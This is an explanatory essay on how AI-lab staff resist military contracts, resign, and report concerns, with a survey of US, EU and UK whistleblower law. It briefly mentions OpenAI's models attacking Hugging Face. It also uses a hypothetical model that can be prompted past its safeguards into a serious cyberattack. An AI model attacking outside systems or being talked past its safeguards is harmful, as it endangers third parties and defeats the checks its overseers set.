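No frontier developer appears to have published a policy that lets employees refuse work on moral grounds. The nearest thing at a large technology company may be a 2018 statement by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the company would support staff who wanted to move off military projects. The statement was about transfers, which a manager could still refuse.

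Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to win, through a union, an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics body, Beatrice Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). In the spring, 98 per cent of voters backed the union bid, but only members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind could vote. In May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered mediated talks, Alliance News reported in *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

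On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) says that by 1 December about 1,200 staff were expecting a vote soon. Winning the ballot would not secure the right to refuse, because an employer that has to recognise a union under the British procedure must bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to discuss more.

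### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

In 2018, Google employees forced the company out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About four thousand employees, by NeuronFeed's count, signed a petition against Google's part in it, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms.

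Two facts make that victory look smaller. Google's head of cloud computing had told staff that the contract was worth only about $9 million, although internal emails suggested it could grow a great deal. The Pentagon also continued Maven without Google. The dispute set back the military's work on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026), but Computer Weekly notes that the military has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war. The staff changed Google's conduct and delayed the programme, which is about as much as a refusal at one company can achieve when other suppliers are willing to do the work.

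The protests against Project Nimbus went very differently, and Google kept the contract. Under the $1.2 billion deal, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, employees staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in total within a week. The company said each of them had taken part in disruptive activity inside its buildings, but the organisers said some had only been standing nearby.

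People stage sit-ins to attract attention, but a sit-in also obstructs other people's work, which gives the employer a reason for dismissal unrelated to the protesters' opinions. An employee who quietly declined to write code for Nimbus would have given Google less of an excuse to fire her, but she would also have attracted much less attention.

### The 2026 letters and what Google signed

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models without restriction. Anthropic refused to allow surveillance of US citizens or lethal strikes without human involvement, and staff at other companies began asking their employers to set the same limits. In February, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. A second letter, "We Will Not Be Divided",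 had early signatures from 175 people at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI.

The second letter addressed the risk that each company would give in because it expected its rivals to. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the signatories as saying that this pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The letter could show where employees stood, but executives were still free to sign a deal, and OpenAI's soon did. After staff dissent, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Because customers were leaving at the same time, nobody can say how much of that the employees achieved.

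In April 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported the letter on Monday 27 April. At four o'clock that afternoon, Google signed a deal allowing its AI to be used in classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

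The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". It also says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers told Beatrice Nolan for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants. On the available evidence, the terms appeared weaker than OpenAI's. The letter kept gathering signatures after the deal, reaching about a thousand by one DeepMind researcher's estimate. Google told staff it was proud of its military work.

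### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to stop the deal from inside the company. He thought that Google would ignore another mass petition and could withstand losing a hundred ordinary researchers, but that a few people it could not replace might be enough to change its decision. He concentrated on Dean, a leader of the Gemini project who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

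Turner organised the February letter to Dean, which he says eventually had about 250 signatures. In March, Dean, Turner and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the signatures added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. Turner also used his holiday to write 25 pages of proposed contract terms, with limits on autonomous targeting and a review body that would tell AI staff when executives overruled it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

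He resigned after Google signed the deal, and knew of only one other person who left over it. Dean left Google in August, but no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon.

Turner could not know what Dean or Hassabis said in private, so he may underrate them. If they pressed for binding limits, they failed. His campaign never tested his theory, because nobody irreplaceable is known to have threatened to leave before the signing. He had good reason to prefer one such person to a coalition of ten, because Google could offer a few of the ten very large bonuses to stay, and the rest, unsure who was still committed, would probably stay too.

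### Why staff seem to have less leverage than in 2018

A refusal costs a company money only if the company can't easily get someone else to do the work. One researcher who declines to sign a risk report causes a day's delay, but a whole evaluation team that declined could hold up the release, because the company could not hire and train replacements in time. A signature on a letter costs the company nothing by itself. It matters because it suggests the signer might later refuse work or resign, and by 2026 Google had reason to doubt that many signers would.

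This may be because the share of employees who signed fell from nearly 5 per cent to about half of one per cent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the start of 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to the April letter, because its organisers mostly sought signatures from AI researchers, who are harder to replace than the average employee.

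Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers, and that companies now hope AI will replace some engineers. She also said that Google had learned from Maven and had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher said that some staff had not heard of the 2026 letter, and that Google never clearly told employees about the negotiations or the contract.

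The product has changed too. Engineers could refuse to build the particular system for Maven, but the 2026 deal gives the Pentagon access to a general-purpose model that Google would have trained anyway. An engineer who wants to withhold her labour from the military would have to stop working on Gemini altogether. The DeepMind union campaign has proposed almost exactly this with "research strikes", in which staff would abstain from work on core products.

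Refusing also became riskier for Google. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court, but Google's executives could see that their company might face similar treatment if it refused. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to similar terms, so Google could say that its own refusal would not deprive the military of anything.

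Employees haven't lost all their influence. Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract in 2026 after an ethics review, which Turner took as a sign that the review can still stop some projects. Comparing Maven with one later deal also doesn't prove that employees' influence has declined steadily, particularly as the Nimbus protests had already failed in 2024.

### The employers' case

In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google says it is proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies that support national security. A reasonable argument for this position is that decisions about military work should be made by people who are accountable for them. Voters choose the government that runs the military, legislators decide what it may lawfully do, and directors answer to shareholders for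 the contracts a company signs. A few hundred employees answer to nobody, and they may not speak for their colleagues. Google DeepMind told WIRED that it had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to staff who opposed one.

A staff veto could also block work that the protesters would support. If six hundred employees can cancel a Pentagon contract, another six hundred might cancel a safety-testing agreement with a government they dislike. When Google left Maven, senior defence officials criticised it for continuing to work in China while failing to support national security.

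The argument is weakest where the law has not caught up with the technology. Legal experts told Fortune that American agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. No legislature clearly chose that result, so an employee who objects to it is pointing out the lack of a democratic decision more than overruling one.

It is also an argument against letting staff decide for the company, and has little bearing on whether one person may step aside. A company can accept a contract and still excuse engineers who object to it, as hospitals excuse staff who object to certain procedures. This is harder in practice with a general-purpose model, because someone who objects to every possible military use of Gemini is asking to be excused from working on Google's main product. Google could reasonably refuse that request, but it would have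 more trouble justifying a refusal to excuse someone from installing the model on a classified network.

### A letter that the bosses signed

The largest employee letter of 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", was published on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not challenge any employer, and it did not ask any company to slow down yet. The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

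*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), by thezvi, reports an early count in which signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff, using employee numbers from LinkedIn. Signing was safest where the chief executive had signed, so the differences between companies are a poor measure of how worried their staff are.

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said soon afterwards that the industry might have to pace development. He was talking about the attack, which had already led OpenAI to pause training, so the letter deserves little credit for his remark. But it did establish that employees' worries at these companies are respectable, which should make it harder for managers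 to treat them as disloyalty.

### Resigning

Jacob Coxon worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Giving up the shares made him more believable, because he no longer stood to gain if alarming claims about powerful AI raised Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared it would cut corners later under pressure to race. His post was an insider's warning about where the industry was heading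 and contained no evidence of hidden wrongdoing.

Two people who stayed at Anthropic then said much the same in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). At Anthropic, at least, senior staff could say that the technology might be catastrophic without resigning. Saying that a particular launch was unsafe, or that a named executive had hidden a result, would test that freedom much more.

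Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action and some proposed bills, but Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as pressing. One senior Democrat said anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Weeks after the post, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models. Coxon may have contributed to that, but so did a summer of security incidents.

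David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, having led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working but said the company wasn't taking enough care as it moved from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human error, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Its dismissal of three safety researchers had also just become public, but TechCrunch reported no link between the two events.

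Robinson's complaint would have been hard to raise through an internal channel, because hotline staff can investigate a missing test result but not a culture of hurrying. Resigning let him make the general argument in public, at length and under his own name. But he also gave up the job in which he could have insisted on a more careful thirteenth report, and OpenAI chooses his successor.

The usual objection to resigning is that the most worried people leave and the decisions pass to those who worry less. Turner answers that staying achieved nothing visible at Google, where executives who had pledged to oppose autonomous weapons took part in the company's decisions and the contract still contained no binding limit. That is a fair point about one deal, but outsiders rarely hear about the bad decisions that someone prevented by staying, so the public record probably makes staying look less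 useful than it is. A sensible rule for employees is to stay while they can name something their presence has recently changed.

Resigning did give Coxon and Turner a new audience. The New York City Council scheduled both to testify on 5 October at a hearing with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Both could make their case from memory and public facts. The researcher with the missing result needs a log on the company's servers and will lose access to it when she leaves, so if she means to report the missing result, she should do so before she resigns.

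## Reporting outside the company, and what contracts and law allow

An employee who wants to take a concern outside the company should first reread what they have signed. Most AI researchers sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and the company may ask them to sign more documents when they leave. In those documents, the company can demand far more silence than a court would enforce. The terms still keep people quiet if they don't know this or can't afford to test it in court.

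### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company. The clause had no end date, and people who signed it were not allowed to mention that it existed. Bullock and Arnold note that it covered criticism based on public facts as well as secrets.

Employers often offer severance pay in exchange for such promises, and a departing employee who declines is no worse off than before. At OpenAI, departing employees who refused could lose vested equity, which was pay for work they had already done. The company could also exclude former staff from its tender offers, the occasional organised share sales that were their only practical way to turn equity into cash.

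Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. This put nearly $2 million at risk, which he said was about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Vox reported the agreement's terms on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that set out OpenAI's power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI had apologised, told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise of silence.

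Nobody is known to have lost equity this way, but that is a weaker defense of OpenAI than it might seem, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if people comply with it. Bullock and Arnold add that OpenAI changed its own practice, not the law, so another AI company could still propose similar terms.

### The four demands of "A Right to Warn"

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and the letter's twelve other signatories made four demands of AI companies. They wanted companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop threatening people's vested pay over such criticism. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They wanted current and former staff to be free to discuss risks, including in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate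 against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after the other routes have failed.

The last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would judge when the other routes had failed, and the company could not take back a secret once it was published. A company that gives up non-disparagement clauses risks little more than some bad press. American law has since partly met the demands on contracts and anonymous reporting, mainly in California, but it has hardly changed on speaking in public.

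### What a contract cannot forbid

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC rewards for tips. OpenAI replied that its policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. No SEC penalty over the agreements is publicly known.

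The complaint rested on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also binds private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology firm, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements required departing employees to give up SEC whistleblower awards. The SEC doesn't need to show that anyone kept quiet. But the SEC has lately put less weight on such cases, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), so a company whose agreements break the rule now runs less risk of a fine.

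A 2016 federal trade-secrets law also protects employees and contractors from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. So the researcher can show her own lawyer the missing test result if she suspects a breach. The immunity doesn't stop the company from dismissing her, and it doesn't apply if she thinks the company is acting dangerously but lawfully.

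California gives some staff more protection. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report the statute protects. Another state law prohibits exit agreements that stop people from discussing unlawful acts at work.

These rules leave much of an ordinary confidentiality agreement enforceable. The company can still sue an employee who gives secrets to a rival or a reporter. It may also be able to enforce a former researcher's promise not to call its strategy reckless, if she took money for the promise and alleges nothing unlawful.

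### California's two laws

A law protects a report only if it covers the person reporting, the subject and the recipient, and the protection is only as strong as the remedy for retaliation. Statutes differ so much on these points that two people can send the same report to the same office and only one of them be protected.

Suppose three people know that the cyberattack result is missing from the risk report. The safety researcher ran the test. A self-employed contractor, hired for three months to attack the model, helped her. A sales employee saw the result in an internal chat while preparing a pitch to an electricity company.

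SB 53 protects the researcher, since her testing work very probably makes her a covered employee and she has reasonable cause to believe the risk report is misleading. She may tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, as well as people with authority inside the company. The Attorney General is a better choice than a federal authority, because only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the statute. If the company retaliates, she can sue, recover her legal fees if she wins, and ask a judge for a temporary order against the company while the case continues.

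SB 53 doesn't protect the contractor if he really is a contractor, but the label in his contract doesn't determine whether he is one. California's Labor Code presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. A company that makes models would struggle to show that about testing them. The code has many exceptions for professionals and small businesses, though, so he should ask a lawyer before relying on this.

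SB 53's whistleblower clause does not cover the sales employee, who has no responsibility for safety incidents. The state's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills much of that gap. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken a law and who tells a government agency or someone inside the company with authority to investigate. This includes violations of SB 53, so the sales employee can report them under the older law. An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can recover lost pay and legal fees, and a court can add a penalty of up to $10,000.

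Section 1102.5 does not cover a danger that breaks no law. If the company published an honest report and then released the model anyway, the sales employee would have nothing to report under that section. The researcher would have to show a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and it is doubtful that an attack would qualify if a person talked the model into it.

In the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. "Illusion" is a fair word for what the contractor gets, but not for the researcher's protection, since she has a real claim and an obvious person to send it to.

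### Securities law

Anyone may send a tip to the SEC, whatever their job or contract. But the SEC polices the treatment of investors, so a missing safety test matters to it only if the omission may have misled people who bought the company's shares. That can happen at a private company, because fraud rules also cover private share sales. A researcher who knows about the missing test rarely sees what the company tells investors. A sales employee who has read the investor presentation and found a claim that the model can't carry out serious attacks has a much better tip.

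SEC whistleblower awards can be large. According to Debevoise, they range from 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. But an employee can't rely on receiving one. The SEC awarded only $60 million in total in the 2025 financial year, a steep fall, and by March 2026 it had charged just one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership.

The order in which someone reports matters more here than in California. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the reward programme, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. If a researcher tells only her manager about an investor fraud and loses her job the next day, the Act doesn't protect her. If she had written to the SEC first, she could claim her job back and double her lost pay. The contractor could make the same report and earn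 the same reward, but Dodd-Frank forbids retaliation in "the terms and conditions of employment", which may not cover his three-month contract.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of listed companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, who report shareholder fraud internally. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the federal bill, reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a subsidiary and not for the listed company itself. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

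The Justice Department runs its own reward programme for reports of certain corporate crimes, which pays only for information the government does not already have. Debevoise points out that this gives employees a reason to skip the internal channel. The programme is unlikely to matter to the researcher, who has no obvious crime to report.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its safety and reporting duties for frontier developers are much like California's, but it has no whistleblower clause because legislators removed one before they passed the bill.

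Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects staff in the state rather well. It covers current and former employees and individual contractors, who can report either a breach of law or an activity that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception, because other states' laws mostly cover only legal violations.

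All three people could therefore tell a public body about the missing result if they worked in Manhattan. They would not need to predict fifty casualties or find a broken rule. On paper, a sales employee in New York can safely report more than one in San Francisco. All three would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, unless they feared, for example, an imminent danger or the destruction of evidence. If the employer retaliates, a court can order reinstatement, lost pay and a penalty of up to $10,000, and can add punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful.

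Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the bill's whistleblower protections as similar to California's, including an anonymous internal channel and notice to covered employees of their rights.

### The European Union

From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the Act. The directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, the self-employed, trainees, job applicants, shareholders and people who work for a contractor or supplier. It also protects colleagues who help them.

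An employee's report must concern a breach, or conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, so an entirely lawful danger does not qualify. But the AI Act gives staff more rules to cite than American law does. A company that provides one of the most capable general-purpose models must test it adversarially, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and keep documentation that includes evaluation results. If the cyberattack result is missing from that documentation as well as from the public report, any of the three could report a suspected breach.

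Employees could report internally, to a national authority, or to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office exchange messages with the sender.

The directive's remedies are strong by American standards. A court must presume that harm done to someone who reported was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Courts can order temporary relief, and no contract can waive the rights the directive grants. The directive also shields people from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. That could matter a lot to a researcher who had copied a test log, because American whistleblower laws mostly protect the report and leave judges to decide whether the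 copying is protected too.

The directive's protection depends on where a person works. It operates through the national laws of member states, so it can help an OpenAI employee in Dublin. The researcher in San Francisco may use the AI Office's tool, and her tip may be valuable, but she could not expect a European court to give her job back. The directive also does not cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, but British law protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows a danger to someone's health or safety. In limited circumstances, it also protects workers who tell the press.

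### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects private employees who report AI dangers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792, would be the first. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labour committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). A bill tracker, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it in committee in July 2026. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress usually finishes that bill in December, so the amendment has a better chance of a vote than S.1792 alone.

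As Gitau and colleagues describe it, S.1792 would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say the defence amendment added contractors, but the original bill already includes independent contractors. A person could report an AI-related breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The report could go to a regulator, law enforcement, the US Attorney General, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act.

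Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could later go to court. The remedies would be reinstatement, double lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The time limit would be six years from the retaliation, and sometimes longer. Companies could not waive these rights by contract or force the dispute into private arbitration.

The grounds for reporting the missing test result differ between this bill and SB 53. A misleading risk report breaks a California statute, which does not count as a breach of federal law. The researcher would therefore do better to report that the model can carry out a serious cyberattack once someone uses prompts to get past its safeguards, and that the company knows this and has not dealt with it. She would not have to show that the model acted without human oversight. The contractor and the sales employee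 could report the same thing.

The table assumes that each person works where the law applies and reports to a recipient that the law lists.

| Law | Safety researcher | Self-employed contractor | Sales employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Protected for reporting the misleading report; doubtful for the danger itself | Not covered, unless legally an employee | Not covered |
| California section 1102.5 | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of law | Not covered, unless legally an employee | Protected on the same terms as the researcher |
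| SEC rules | Protected if the tip concerns misled investors and reaches the SEC first | May report and earn a reward; protection from retaliation doubtful | Same as the researcher, and may know more |
| New York section 740 | Protected for a danger or a breach | Same | Same |
| EU directive | Protected for a breach of the AI Act | Same | Same |
| S.1792 (a bill, not law) | Protected for a danger the company has not dealt with | Same | Same |

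### How far the cover should extend

Bullock and Arnold think S.1792 strikes roughly the right balance. It requires only that companies not retaliate, follows precedents such as the protection for railway workers who report hazardous conditions, and excludes highly speculative harms. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to widen it in many places, and their case is stronger for some changes than for others.

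Gitau and colleagues are most persuasive on outside evaluators. Frontier developers give independent testing groups early access to models, often under unpaid partnerships. A tester might discover that the developer had published only the flattering results. The House version of the bill before the U.S. Congress defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work, so the developer would not be the tester's employer and the bill would not stop it from punishing the tester. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. These people could still report only to the government or inside the company, so the added risk to trade secrets looks small.

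They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI law, because states have passed most existing AI rules. Without that change, the bill would protect a researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 to a federal agency only if she presented the breach as a danger.

The phrase about failing to "appropriately respond" is harder to judge. Gitau and colleagues would delete it, because the bill doesn't define an appropriate response and no other federal whistleblower law has such a test. A company could point to any safeguard, however weak, and argue that the researcher had no right to complain. They see no clear benefit in the phrase, but it does distinguish companies that ignore a danger from those already fixing it, which matters because almost every frontier model poses some substantial danger if its safeguards fail. Even so, deleting it seems better, because an employee who misjudges the company's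 response could lose her job, which is worse than a regulator losing an afternoon to a report about a problem already being fixed.

The OpenAI dispute points to a gap in the bill, which doubles lost pay without stating whether unvested shares count as pay. Gitau and colleagues cite a recent case, *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages. Using self-reported figures, they put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. After a year out of work, such an engineer would receive around $560,000 if only salary were doubled, or about $1.1 million if equity were included.

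Foreign staff may care more about their visas. Someone on an H-1B, the most common work visa in the industry, needs an employer to sponsor it and generally has at most 60 days to find another job after losing one. Gitau and colleagues propose letting whistleblowers stay and work for up to two years, with renewals, while a complaint is pending. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a complaint to gain time, so the requirement of a "credible showing" of retaliation would have to be strict enough to screen out such complaints.

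The analysis goes too far in the punishments it proposes. A fine of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, or $50 million per violation for a company earning $5 billion, would matter to at least a large company. But Gitau and colleagues also propose prison for individual managers, for up to one year, or up to five if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger. The bill exists mainly to protect reports of that kind, so the longer maximum would usually apply. The offence would require intent to retaliate, but even a small risk of prosecution might make a manager hesitate to dismiss someone who really had stolen model weights.

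### Bills that would override state law

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would forbid AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully report violations of federal AI law. Unlike SB 53, it would not require companies to tell staff about their rights or give them an anonymous internal reporting process. For three years, it would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

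That override could weaken whistleblower protection even if the text of the protections stayed the same. Section 1102.5 would probably survive as a law of general application. But if California could no longer enforce SB 53's rules on risk reports, the sales employee might have no breach to report. Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups made this argument in a joint letter the previous December, in which they backed S.1792 but opposed passing it in exchange for an override of state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, the override made it harmful on balance.

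Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and it was referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes mandatory incident reports, licensed outside auditors and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Employees should check whether each of these bills protects people who report and whether it overrides state law, because an override without that protection would leave many of them worse off than they are now.

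### Journalists and outside evaluators

None of the American laws described here, in force or proposed, protects a private-sector employee who gives confidential information to a journalist. Boeing dismissed two auditors for telling the Seattle Post-Intelligencer about weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and they sued. In 2011 a federal appeals court, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected reports to the government, to Congress and to supervisors, but not to the press. The auditors might have been protected if they had reported the same facts to the SEC.

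Federal employees already have a right to go straight to the public, though Gitau and colleagues call such a right unprecedented in the United States. Their claim is true of these laws for private companies. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The law that covered him protects public disclosures unless a statute forbids them or the information is officially secret. Congress could extend a similar right to employees of AI companies, though it would have to find an equivalent of those exceptions for trade secrets.

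The EU directive offers a narrower model. It protects a person who goes public after an authority has failed to act, normally within three months. It also protects someone who reasonably believes that the public is in imminent or manifest danger, that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or that the authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach. Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for S.1792, but theirs would also let an employee go public if she reasonably expected retaliation for reporting inside the company. Many employees could reasonably expect that, so this exception might make the other conditions largely irrelevant. Requiring a failed report first is easier to defend, because the employee would have a dated record of her attempt.

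Telling an outside evaluator may be no safer legally than telling a reporter, though it feels much safer because the evaluator understands the test and has no wish to publish an exploit. A private testing group is not a government agency, and its staff are not the employee's supervisors, so a researcher who sends it her result without permission has leaked it. The same problem arises with an embedded assessor, a member of an outside evaluation group who works inside the company with staff-like access. SB 53 and section 1102.5 may not protect a report to that assessor.

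The company can at least authorise conversations with an assessor without waiting for Congress, by telling staff in writing that they may discuss any safety concern with the assessor. A researcher who has not seen such a permission should ask for it before she mentions the missing result.

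## How insider-risk programmes work and why they flag critics

An insider-risk programme is the staff, monitoring tools and rules a company uses to look for employees who might harm it. Banks and defence contractors have run them for years, and frontier developers are now building their own, partly with former intelligence officers. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures from Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks hiring. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

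An insider-risk programme can flag critics even if nobody running it has anything against them, because of what its software counts and because there are few real thieves to find.

### From the job application to the interview room

The company starts by vetting applicants, checking that they are who they claim to be and that their degrees and past jobs are real. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it has been and expects to remain a target of people "seeking employment under false identities", according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. For a sensitive post, the company may also look for debts or foreign ties that someone could use to pressure the applicant.

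Vetting before hire can only catch someone who is already a threat. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, write that most known insiders became threats after they joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. This claim covers only insiders who were caught, and a trained infiltrator may be harder to catch than a disgruntled engineer. But it explains why companies keep monitoring employees they have already vetted.

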